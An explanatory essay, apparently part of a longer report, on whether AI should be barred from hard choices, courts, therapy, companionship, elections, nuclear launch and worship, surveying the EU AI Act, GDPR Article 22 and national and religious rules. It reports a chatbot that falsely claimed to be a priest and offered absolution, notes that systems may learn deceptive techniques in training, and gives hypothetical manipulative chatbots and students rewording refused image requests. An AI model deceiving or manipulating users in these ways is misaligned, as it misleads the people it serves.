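In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Bryce Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not settle hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number, and Goodman argues that parity makes this impossible. The same problem affects proposals to have AI learn people's values by watching what they choose. On Chang's account, a person facing options on a par can commit to one of them, and the commitment gives her a new reason to prefer it. Someone who commits to music may have had no earlier preference for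 it that a machine could have learned.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. Some people think fairness means applying the same rules to men and women, while others think it depends on whether both groups get similar results. Researchers have collected more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and some of the most important ones conflict in nearly all real cases. Goodman considers some of these conceptions to be on a par. If so, people would have to commit to one before an algorithm could apply it.

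One reply is that people facing hard choices simply do not know which option is better. Chang, as Goodman reports, answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. Someone who has tasted both has no facts left to discover, yet adding whipped cream to the pie may not settle the choice. A skeptic could answer that people compare tastes too roughly for a small improvement to change their judgment. If so, there is a ranking after all, and a good enough system might find it.

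Goodman's argument also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. Software can score careers separately for security and artistic pleasure, discard any that is worse on both, and let the user choose among the rest. Even a language model trained with a single score need not rank careers on a single scale, because the score rates its answers, and the model can answer that neither career is better. Parity is a problem for systems that must pick the option with the highest number, which include many automated decision systems but not all uses of AI.

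Chang opposes a ban on machines that decide for people. She doubts that governments could enforce one, and notes that algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage. She wants designers to build machines that detect hard choices and bring in a person when one arises. She thinks flipping a coin would be an acceptable substitute if the machine were merely uncertain, but not when the choice is hard.

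Kozlovski accepts that software that picks a career would be easy to write, but a person who used it would lose the chance to decide what kind of life to lead. This supports a narrow exclusion, in which AI may describe the options and eliminate the bad ones but may not choose among those that are on a par. The implications are less clear for a court, where the judge makes a commitment that the defendant has to live with.

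### When people adopt the measure as their goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people's values stay the same while the system changes the world. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how values can change through "value capture", in which people with a rich set of values encounter a simplified measure of them and adopt the measure as their own goal. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about the step count, and walk on an injured ankle to raise it. The same has happened to a worshipper who values an app's daily streak more than the prayer.

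Value capture undermines the rule of stopping when things get worse. That rule depends on people noticing that the score is rising while something else they value is declining. Once they care mainly about the score, they see only an improvement. Satisfaction surveys would not reveal the problem either, because users would truthfully report getting what they wanted.

Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases but does not think distortion alone shows that a proxy is bad, since people can use proxies when their real values are too complicated to apply. People also change their goals for good reasons. A woman who takes up running for her health and comes to care about her race times has not necessarily lost anything. Calling her captured would require evidence that she would reject the new goal if she thought about why she started running. Such evidence is hard to collect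 because by then she may judge her old values by the new ones.

### Weaker optimization, learned values and human targets

These arguments are strongest against a powerful system that pursues an incomplete objective for a long time. Software that transcribes a hearing or suggests three books is unlikely to push anything to an extreme. The mathematics therefore gives little support to banning all AI from a domain, and more to limiting what a system may maximize, how much it may change, and how long it may run before someone reviews the objective.

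The arguments also weaken if AI can learn the values that its designers left out. A content service that asked users each month what they regretted watching would have some information about their well-being, and a capable system could ask better questions than a fixed survey. Asking would help most with attributes that people can describe but designers forgot, and less where people cannot say what they have lost or have not yet decided what they want. The results about wrong trade-offs also suggest that the system must learn how much each value matters, as well as which values to include.

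Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about human workers, and human institutions had the same problem long before AI. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* recounts how French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every dead rat in 1902, and residents responded by breeding rats. Replacing software with people does not help if the people have to meet the same target.

People have some advantages over an optimizer. Many care about the unmeasured part of their work, and a clerk who thinks a target is foolish may quietly ignore it. People also work slowly, which leaves more time to notice the damage. But a strong enough incentive can erode these advantages. A court that banned AI but promoted judges based on how many cases they closed would still push them to optimize that number.

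## What the EU AI Act bans and what it only regulates

The European Union's AI Act, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), works much like a product-safety law, whereas most arguments for exclusion begin with a domain, such as friendship or criminal justice, and consider what AI would do to it. The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, bans a few uses and sets conditions for others.

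### Four levels of risk

The Act defines four levels of risk. Article 5 bans practices with unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and the organizations that use them have duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a transparency risk, so people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine or artificial content. Most other software, such as a spam filter, carries minimal risk, and the Act imposes no duties on it.

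According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5 prohibits practices, not technologies. The same credit-scoring program can be high-risk when it uses a customer's income and debts, and illegal when it uses data about unrelated parts of her life. No article of the Act bans AI from an entire domain.

The Act does not cover some uses of AI, including systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. It also places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, which leaves out much of intimate life. A woman who uses software to check her husband's messages for signs of an affair does not break the Act, though the company that sold her the software must still follow it.

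### The nine prohibited practices

Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The ninth, on AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material, has applied since December 2, 2026. The table describes all nine in plain words. Its descriptions of the original eight are based on the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), issued by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

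| Practice | What the Act forbids | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm | Lawful persuasion; manipulation unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Using someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort behavior, with the same likelihood of harm | Weaknesses that anyone may have, such as loneliness |
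| Social scoring | Rating people over time and then treating them worse in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, such as credit scoring from income and debts |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
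| Face scraping | Building facial recognition databases from images gathered indiscriminately online or from security cameras | Targeted collection |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorization | Using bodily data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data |
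| Live remote identification | Recognizing people in public places in real time for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims and suspects; preventing attacks and threats to life |
| Intimate images and child abuse material | Generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or any child sexual abuse material | Explicit consent, for images of adults; lawful police work and safety testing, for child abuse material |

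Exclusions can forbid AI from making decisions, steering people, standing in for a person or measuring people. Article 5 mostly restricts measuring, with six of its nine bans covering scoring, identifying or predicting people. Two more concern steering, and the ban on intimate images fits none of the four functions because it concerns what software may depict. The social scoring ban also covers some decisions, but only those that follow from a score. No ban covers AI standing in for a person, such as a friend, a lawyer or a priest.

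A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that small and medium-sized firms face whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a ministry or police force may face no fine.

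The ban on live identification has the most detailed exceptions. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a member state must pass a law before its police can use any of them. A judge or independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The ban covers only real-time identification, so police may search recorded footage for a suspect's face if they have authorization.

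### Manipulation

A system breaks the manipulation ban only if it meets all of the following conditions. It must use subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The techniques must be intended to distort someone's behavior, or actually distort it, by impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

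The ban on harmful manipulation can apply even if a system's makers did not intend the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system may learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance in training. Makers have a defense if the manipulation was incidental and they took suitable precautions.

The ban covers only steering that involves significant harm, so in practice the Act leaves most other steering alone. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities are to consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking remains legal because the smokers' discomfort is temporary and their health improves. Yet the Commission explains the ban as a protection of autonomy, and the smokers have no more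 control over a hidden influence that is good for them than over one that is bad.

A dating app that keeps its customers single to increase their time in the app would probably be legal. The way it ranks profiles might not count as a manipulative technique, and an authority would have to show that extra months without a partner amount to significant harm.

Violations of the ban on exploiting vulnerability are easier to prove in one respect than violations of the manipulation ban, because nobody has to show that the victim's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The ban protects children, older people, people with disabilities, and people in a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The Commission's examples include a game that analyzes each child's behavior and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Lonely people are not a protected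 group, because anyone may be lonely, but the manipulation ban can still protect them.

### Social scores, predicted crimes and moods

The social scoring ban applies to companies as well as governments. It prohibits scores that lead to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, as when an insurer sets the price of life insurance from irrelevant details of a customer's bank spending. It also prohibits scores that lead to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, as when a city withdraws benefits from residents who return library books late. The rule about unrelated contexts resembles Walzer's objection to letting success in one sphere of life bring advantages in another, except that it bars penalties rather than advantages.

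An official cannot avoid the ban just by adding a human opinion to the score. The Commission considers the ban to apply if the score plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. A score is lawful, however, if it uses relevant data and leads to a proportionate response. For example, an insurer may charge a driver more after a device in the car records speeding, provided the increase matches the added risk.

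The lawmakers banned crime prediction because they reasoned that people should be judged on what they have done rather than on what software predicts they will do. Police may not use AI to flag a man as a future burglar solely because of his address, debts and number of children. If they have already found his fingerprints at a burgled house, they may use AI to help assess his involvement. They may also use AI to predict which streets will have burglaries, as long as they do not turn that into a prediction about a particular person.

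The word "solely" limits the ban. The guidelines include bail decisions among the occasions for predicting crime, but a risk score that also draws on verifiable facts about a defendant's conduct is likely to be legal, though high-risk. The ban therefore only partly addresses Susienka's complaint that software judges a person by facts about similar people, because those facts may still contribute to a score that also considers the person's own conduct.

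The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban on emotion recognition, which the European Parliament called for in 2023. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes products marketed as able to read workers' feelings from their faces, voices, posture or brain activity. The ban applies from recruitment to dismissal and includes remote work. Employers may still measure fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state, and may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads those exceptions narrowly, so an office may not use them to monitor staff for stress, burnout or depression.

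Supporters of this ban argue that the technology is unreliable and that employers have power over their workers. Better software might fix the first problem but not the second. The ban has no accuracy threshold, so it would apply even to a perfect mood detector. Because it also names two domains, work and education, it comes closer than anything else in Article 5 to protecting a domain however well AI performs, although it prohibits only one use of AI in each.

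### The ban added in 2026

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The original Act did not specifically prohibit them. In 2025 the Commission proposed an omnibus law, a package of amendments to simplify the Act, but left the prohibitions in Article 5 unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several governments and political groups in the European Parliament then pushed for a ban. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on June 16, and it became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in July. The regulation added separate points on intimate images and on child sexual abuse material, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists together as the ninth prohibited practice.

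The ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person explicitly consented to their creation. It does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or edits that reveal nothing more, such as a brighter background. A doctor may create a nude image of an unconscious patient if treatment requires it.

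A company may not sell a system intended to make such images. It also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without making significant technical changes, and the company has no adequate safeguards. For example, if students can undress a classmate in a photograph by rewording a refused request, a company that knows this and does nothing is breaking the law. If the company has strong filters and fixes reported weaknesses, it may be complying with the law, but a student who deliberately gets around the filters can still be liable. The law does not punish someone who gets such an image by accident.

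Of the Act's bans, this one deals most directly with intimate life, but it protects consent rather than intimacy in general. Two consenting adults may have AI make explicit images of them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced that draft guidelines on the new rules are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

### Courts, elections and the domains the Act leaves out

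The Act lists some uses of AI in courts and elections as high-risk. For courts, the list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. For elections, it covers AI intended to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. Software that only organizes a campaign, for example by planning volunteers' routes, is not on the list because voters never see its output.

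Recital 61 of the Act allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law and cannot create a ban of its own, and Article 5 does not ban automated verdicts. The Act relies instead on its duty of human oversight. Letting software issue verdicts would conflict with that duty and with other laws, including data protection rules on automated decisions.

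Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, test for accuracy and build in human oversight. Before selling a system, they must assess it against these requirements. A court or other organization that uses a high-risk system must assign a competent person to oversee it, and public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. People must be told that such a system helped make a decision about them, and they can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal effects.

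A system on the high-risk list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The maker decides whether its system qualifies and has to document its reasons, which authorities can demand to see. The omnibus law kept the duty to register exempt systems publicly but reduced the information required.

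None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards were late, and the omnibus law moved the date to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as courts and elections, and to August 2, 2028, for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A company that starts selling a campaign tool before the December 2027 deadline can keep selling it without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design.

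The list has no such entry for worship or love. The Act mentions religion mainly to protect believers from discrimination and surveillance, for example by banning software that infers someone's faith from their face. It has no rule about sermons, prayer or confession. Apart from the ban on intimate images, it affects relationships mostly through general rules on manipulation and disclosure. A chatbot may act as someone's priest or girlfriend as long as it discloses that it is a machine and does not manipulate the person into serious harm.

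### Four cases

A companion chatbot might tell a lonely man that it will miss him unless he upgrades to a €15-a-month subscription. The ban on exploiting vulnerability does not apply unless he also belongs to a protected group, for example because he is deep in debt. The claim to miss him may well be deceptive, but the ban on manipulation also requires significant harm, and €15 a month is hardly that. The chatbot is therefore not banned, and companionship is not a high-risk use. The manipulation ban could apply if the chatbot drew him into spending his savings or made him so dependent that he became suicidal. EU consumer law may help sooner, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm.

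The EU AI Act allows a tool that reads a case file and drafts the verdict, but classifies it as high-risk because it helps a judge apply the law to particular facts. Its maker could hardly call drafting a verdict a narrow procedural task, even if the judge rewrites every page. A program that removes names from finished judgments before publication would not be high-risk.

The EU AI Act bans software that scores call-center employees' moods from their voices. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, so the employees' consent would not make it legal. Using the same software only on customers would be legal but high-risk, and the employer would have to make sure it did not also infer the employees' emotions. The ban does not cover software that infers employees' moods from the words of their emails, because the Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a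 voice or a face. That software could still be high-risk as a way of monitoring workers.

A campaign tool that writes a different message for each voter is high-risk, because it is meant to influence votes and voters see what it produces. It is not illegal if its messages are honest. EU rules on political advertising also require online campaigns to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them, and forbid profiling them by sensitive data such as religion. If the tool told some voters that their polling station had closed, it would be using a deceptive technique. It is less clear whether the Act bans this, because a lost vote does not fit easily into the types of harm the Commission describes. The main types are physical, psychological and financial, and the Commission mentions broader harm to society mostly as something that may accompany them.

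### Criticism from both directions

Some critics think the exceptions weaken the bans too much. Under the Act, software that merely detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, does not count as emotion recognition. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, warned the Dutch data protection authority that companies could present mood detectors as smile detectors. Wolters Kluwer adds that the safety exception leaves room to monitor stress and attention in industries such as construction and transport, where an employer could use the same readings to judge productivity. The Commission strengthens the critics' case by saying that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines.

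The exceptions weaken some bans more than others. An ordinary office has no plausible safety reason to score its staff's moods, so the ban on emotion recognition still rules out a product that companies have tried to sell. The ban on crime prediction is easier to get around, because police usually have some fact about a suspect to add to a profile and may then argue that the prediction no longer rests solely on the profile.

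Other critics complain that the bans are vague and may deter harmless uses. The Act does not define "subliminal techniques", "manipulative techniques" or "significant harm", and the Commission's guidelines repeatedly call for a case-by-case assessment. Foo (2025) reported in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police* that companies were struggling with the complexity and cost of complying. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the guidelines seem to contradict the Act by applying the bans to systems a company develops for itself, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product's release.

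The emotion ban can also disadvantage workers. A nurse might welcome a wristband that warned her of approaching burnout, but the ban prevents her hospital from using one for general staff monitoring. Supporters can answer that the hospital would also learn which nurses were struggling, and that employees cannot easily refuse a program their employer recommends. Those are good reasons to keep the readings from the hospital but weaker reasons to deny them to the nurse, who remains free to buy a wristband for her own use.

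Both groups of critics can object to the phrase "significant harm", because it allows a good deal of manipulation and also leaves honest companies unsure where the limit is. Lawmakers could replace it with a number, such as a loss of €1,000. Companies would then know exactly what the law required, but a company could set its chatbot to stop just below that amount.

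## Other laws and religious rules that reserve decisions to people

The EU AI Act lets software help a judge with most of a case and relies on human oversight to ensure that a person decides the verdict. Other rules directly reserve a particular decision or role for a person. The oldest of these laws date from the 1970s, soon after Weizenbaum's book appeared, and some of the religious rules are centuries older.

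### France's 1978 rule on profiles in court

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a French government plan to link citizens' files through a single identification number. The outcry led parliament to pass a data protection law in December 1977, though the law is dated January 1978. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing any decision that involves assessing human behavior on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private bodies may not use such a profile as the sole basis for a similar decision.

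The rule for courts is much stricter, because the word "sole" appears only in the rule for authorities and private bodies. Suppose software predicts from a man's age, address and work history that he will be unreliable. An employer could turn him down partly because of the prediction if it also had other reasons. A judge apparently could not rely on the prediction even in part, and reviewing it carefully would not change that. The rule for courts therefore restricts the use of automated assessments of people as well as automated decisions. It does not affect software that calculates interest on an unpaid bill, because that involves no judgment of anyone's behavior.

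French lawmakers have since reworded the rule but kept its substance. A ministerial reply from December 2019, reproduced in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), called the rule the main guarantee against a wholly algorithmic justice system. The reply also urged caution because software tested on European case law still gave wrong answers at least 20 percent of the time, too often even for a tool that only assists a judge. Better software would remove that reason for caution, but the 1978 rule would still apply because it has no accuracy threshold.

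### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The French rule for authorities and private bodies was a model for an EU directive in 1995, and then for Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such a decision in three cases:

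- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the result. Article 22 therefore mostly guarantees access to a human after the machine has decided. (A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.)

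In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to settle what counts as a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whether to lend.

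The court ruled that the score was itself a decision because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

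The ruling addresses the problem of a judge who detains everyone above a cut-off score. The outcome depended on a finding of fact about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In an invented example, one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while another looks at their salaries and rejects 55. The score is clearly a decision at the first bank, but probably not at the second. The court set no percentage, so a credit agency may have to find out how its customers use a score before it knows whether the score is legal.

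The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April, a compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition but loosened the exception for contracts. For example, a bank could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a clerk could have made it. According to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), national governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, but they still need a deal with the European Parliament.

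### Verdicts reserved to judges in Italy and China

When Italian courts use AI, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 leaves to the magistrate every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what ruling to issue (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Courts may use AI to organize their services, simplify judicial work and handle administration, under rules from the justice ministry. The same law leaves medical decisions to doctors and allows lawyers and other professionals to use AI only to support work that remains mainly their own.

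The article sets no penalty and does not define when helping with a decision amounts to making it. A judge might ask a language model which of two witnesses is more credible, agree with the answer and sign the judgment. She has formally made the decision, but the model has done much of the assessment that the law reserves to her. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, describes Italy's rules as transitional and deeply uncertain in interpretation and application. The French rule of 1978 is narrower but easier to apply to such a case, because it concerns what the judge relied on.

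China's rule is the more explicit of the two about future progress. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbids using AI to decide any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, which makes the exclusion one of principle. Judges may treat AI output only as a reference and remain accountable for the result, and users may decline the court's AI tools or stop using them at any time. The opinion is a judicial policy and sets no specific penalty. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

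Most of the opinion promotes AI. It tells courts to develop software that reviews evidence, finds similar cases, drafts documents, separates simple cases from complex ones, and warns when a judgment departs from the usual standard. Such a warning could help a burglar who got four years when another judge would have given two. It could also lead judges to follow the software to avoid justifying themselves, especially if their superiors see the warnings. Judges would still make the decisions, as the rule requires, but with less freedom.

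### France's ban on profiling judges

France has also restricted the use of software to study judges. A 2016 law opened court decisions to the public, and the justice ministry said in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale that it expected automated tools to reuse them. Such tools could show how often each judge granted asylum or refused bail. In 2019 parliament prohibited this for named individuals. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale contains the wording, which forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks if the purpose or effect is to "evaluate, analyze, compare or predict" their real or supposed professional practices. The penal code provides for up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

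The ban prohibits prediction but does not restrict decisions. It does not mention AI, so it appears to also cover a researcher using a spreadsheet. People may still analyze rulings by court, region or type of case, as long as they do not use names to assess individuals.

*Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a blog post by pommedeterresautee, a developer who had testified on the subject, recounts an official review's fears. Litigants who wanted to influence the result could use scores to choose a favorable court or to target individual judges in personal campaigns. People might also lose faith in the courts if they came to think that the result depended on who was judging.

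The third fear is a weaker reason for a ban. If results do depend on the judge, people have a reason to doubt the courts, and the ban makes that dependence harder to prove. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's complaint about "noise" in sentencing rests on comparisons between judges. Researchers can make such comparisons without publishing names, but a defendant who wants to show that a judge is unusually harsh needs to know which rulings that judge made. The ban may also favor large law firms, whose lawyers remember how each local judge tends to rule.

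### Therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, does much of what Weizenbaum wanted for psychotherapy. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

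Therapists in Illinois may still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep records, but they need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. The law exempts faith-based counseling by clergy, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, applies more directly to AI companies. It bars them from claiming that a system can provide mental health care, and from programming it to provide a service that would count as professional care if a person provided it. Licensed professionals may use AI only for administrative work. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. A Utah law from the same year allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also restricts advertising within the conversation and the sale of users' data.

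The Illinois and Nevada laws would prohibit a company from offering a chatbot as therapy even if it cured depression as reliably as the best therapist. McCarthy's question of what would be wrong with a program that worked therefore applies to both laws. Legislators could give Weizenbaum's reply about how patients come to see themselves, or they could answer that a chatbot, unlike a therapist, has no license to lose. The lack of a license would justify holding a company responsible for its chatbot's advice, but it is a weaker reason to prohibit a chatbot that has proved safe.

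Both laws mainly harm people who cannot afford a therapist or get an appointment soon. Someone facing a six-month wait, for example, may lose the only treatment available that night. That person can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot, since the Illinois law restricts what companies offer as therapy and does not punish clients, but may then have much the same conversation with a product that was not designed to treat depression.

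### Companions and spouses

Laws on companion chatbots mostly permit the product and regulate how it behaves. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that does not comply.

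California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to disclose that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for one. A company that knows a user is a minor must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Users harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. An earlier version would have required companies to keep chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages compulsive use. Legislators removed that provision, so the law regulates disclosure and safety more than what the chatbot optimizes.

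Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would bar companies from designing humanlike chatbots with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or making them dependent. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours, have a person take over when someone threatens suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They also could not let a chatbot imitate an elderly user's relatives. The rule on goals resembles the compromise based on Radin's work, which would limit what companies optimize chatbot partners for. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because a company can reward long conversations without listing dependence as a goal. Inspectors would have to examine what the company's training rewards.

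The draft's rule on imitating relatives comes closest to a true exclusion, since it forbids AI to stand in for a particular person. It would protect an old man from believing that his dead son was calling, but it would also stop him from talking to a simulation of his son even if he knew it was a simulation and wanted to talk to it.

Some American legislators have focused on AI's legal status. Utah enacted a law in 2024 that prevents its public bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from marrying a human or another AI system, owning property or managing a company. The bill would not punish anyone for holding a wedding with a chatbot, but the marriage would have no legal effect. Because people could still have relationships with AI, the bill is easier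 for liberals to accept than a ban on companions. However, it would also write into law a claim about sentience that future evidence might contradict.

### Political targeting and nuclear launch

EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, limits the data that campaigns can use to target voters with political advertising, whether or not AI is involved. Online targeting may use only personal data collected from the person concerned, requires that person's explicit consent, and may not involve profiling by sensitive data. A party therefore cannot buy a list of a voter's purchases and use it to choose which advertisements she sees. Campaigns also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Data protection authorities can fine violators up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

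A campaign can still have AI write a thousand versions of a slogan. It can also place an advertisement about farm subsidies beside an article on farming, and send newsletters to its own subscribers. The regulation makes it harder to find out what would sway a particular voter, but campaigns can still use software to find out what sways voters in general. Smaller parties may lose more than large ones, because they have fewer subscribers and less money to spend on advertisements that also reach people who will never vote for them.

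Several governments have said that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but these commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress adopted a related statement of policy in its defense authorization act for 2025. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. About 60 countries had endorsed a similar principle at a summit in Seoul two months earlier, though China did not.

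Supporters often cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 a warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His case shows how valuable a second, independent judgment can be when a mistake could kill millions, though one case cannot show that people generally judge better than machines.

The American commitment covers more than the Biden–Xi statement because it includes the information that reaches the president. This matters for the same reason as in the SCHUFA case. If an AI system reported an attack and recommended a response, a president with a few minutes to decide might follow the recommendation almost every time. A human would still give the launch order, but the recommendation would in practice determine it. Even the American wording, however, permits AI to analyze the warning data as long as people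 check it, because a human "in the loop" is a form of oversight.

### Preaching, pastoral care and sacred texts

Catholic canon law allows only priests to hear sacramental confessions, and only priests or deacons to give the homily, the sermon at Mass. These rules exclude an AI preacher, but they don't stop a priest from reading aloud a sermon written by AI.

Pope Leo XIV addressed that gap in February 2026, when he told the priests of Rome to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. He reasoned that a preacher shares his faith, which AI can never do. This reason applies more to witness in preaching than to teaching. The pope offered this as guidance and attached no penalty.

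*Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 Vatican document on AI and human intelligence, is broader and contains few detailed rules. It accepts AI that helps people form real connections, but warns that people who substitute technology for relationships with God and others get only a lifeless image of those relationships. It also says that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person. Leo took a similar view in an interview published in September 2025, saying he had refused to authorize an avatar of himself that would have given people a virtual audience with the pope.

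In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers released "Father Justin", a chatbot in clerical dress that answered questions about the faith. Users soon reported that it had claimed to be a real priest and offered absolution. Within days the group removed the collar and the title. The chatbot continued as a lay character and no longer appeared to hold an office that the church reserves to ordained men.

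Jewish law reserves the writing of Torah scrolls used in worship to qualified scribes, who must write with the intention of making a sacred text. In 2014 the Jewish Museum Berlin exhibited a robot that wrote out the Torah with pen and ink, much faster than a scribe could. Its scroll was not fit for use in a synagogue, and would not have been even if nobody could tell it apart from a scribe's.

The same tradition welcomes the use of computers to check scrolls. A single missing or malformed letter can make a scroll unfit, and for decades specialists have used software to find mistakes that human readers overlooked. A person must write the scroll but a machine may check it, which reverses the usual arrangement in which AI drafts and a human reviews. Although a scroll takes a scribe about a year, the rule causes little hardship because communities do not urgently need more scrolls. A similar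 rule for verdicts or therapy would burden people waiting for a hearing or treatment.

### The rules side by side

| Domain | Rule | What is forbidden | Who may still use AI, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | France's data law (1978) | Basing a decision that assesses behavior on an automated personality profile | Judges, for calculations and other tasks that do not profile anyone |
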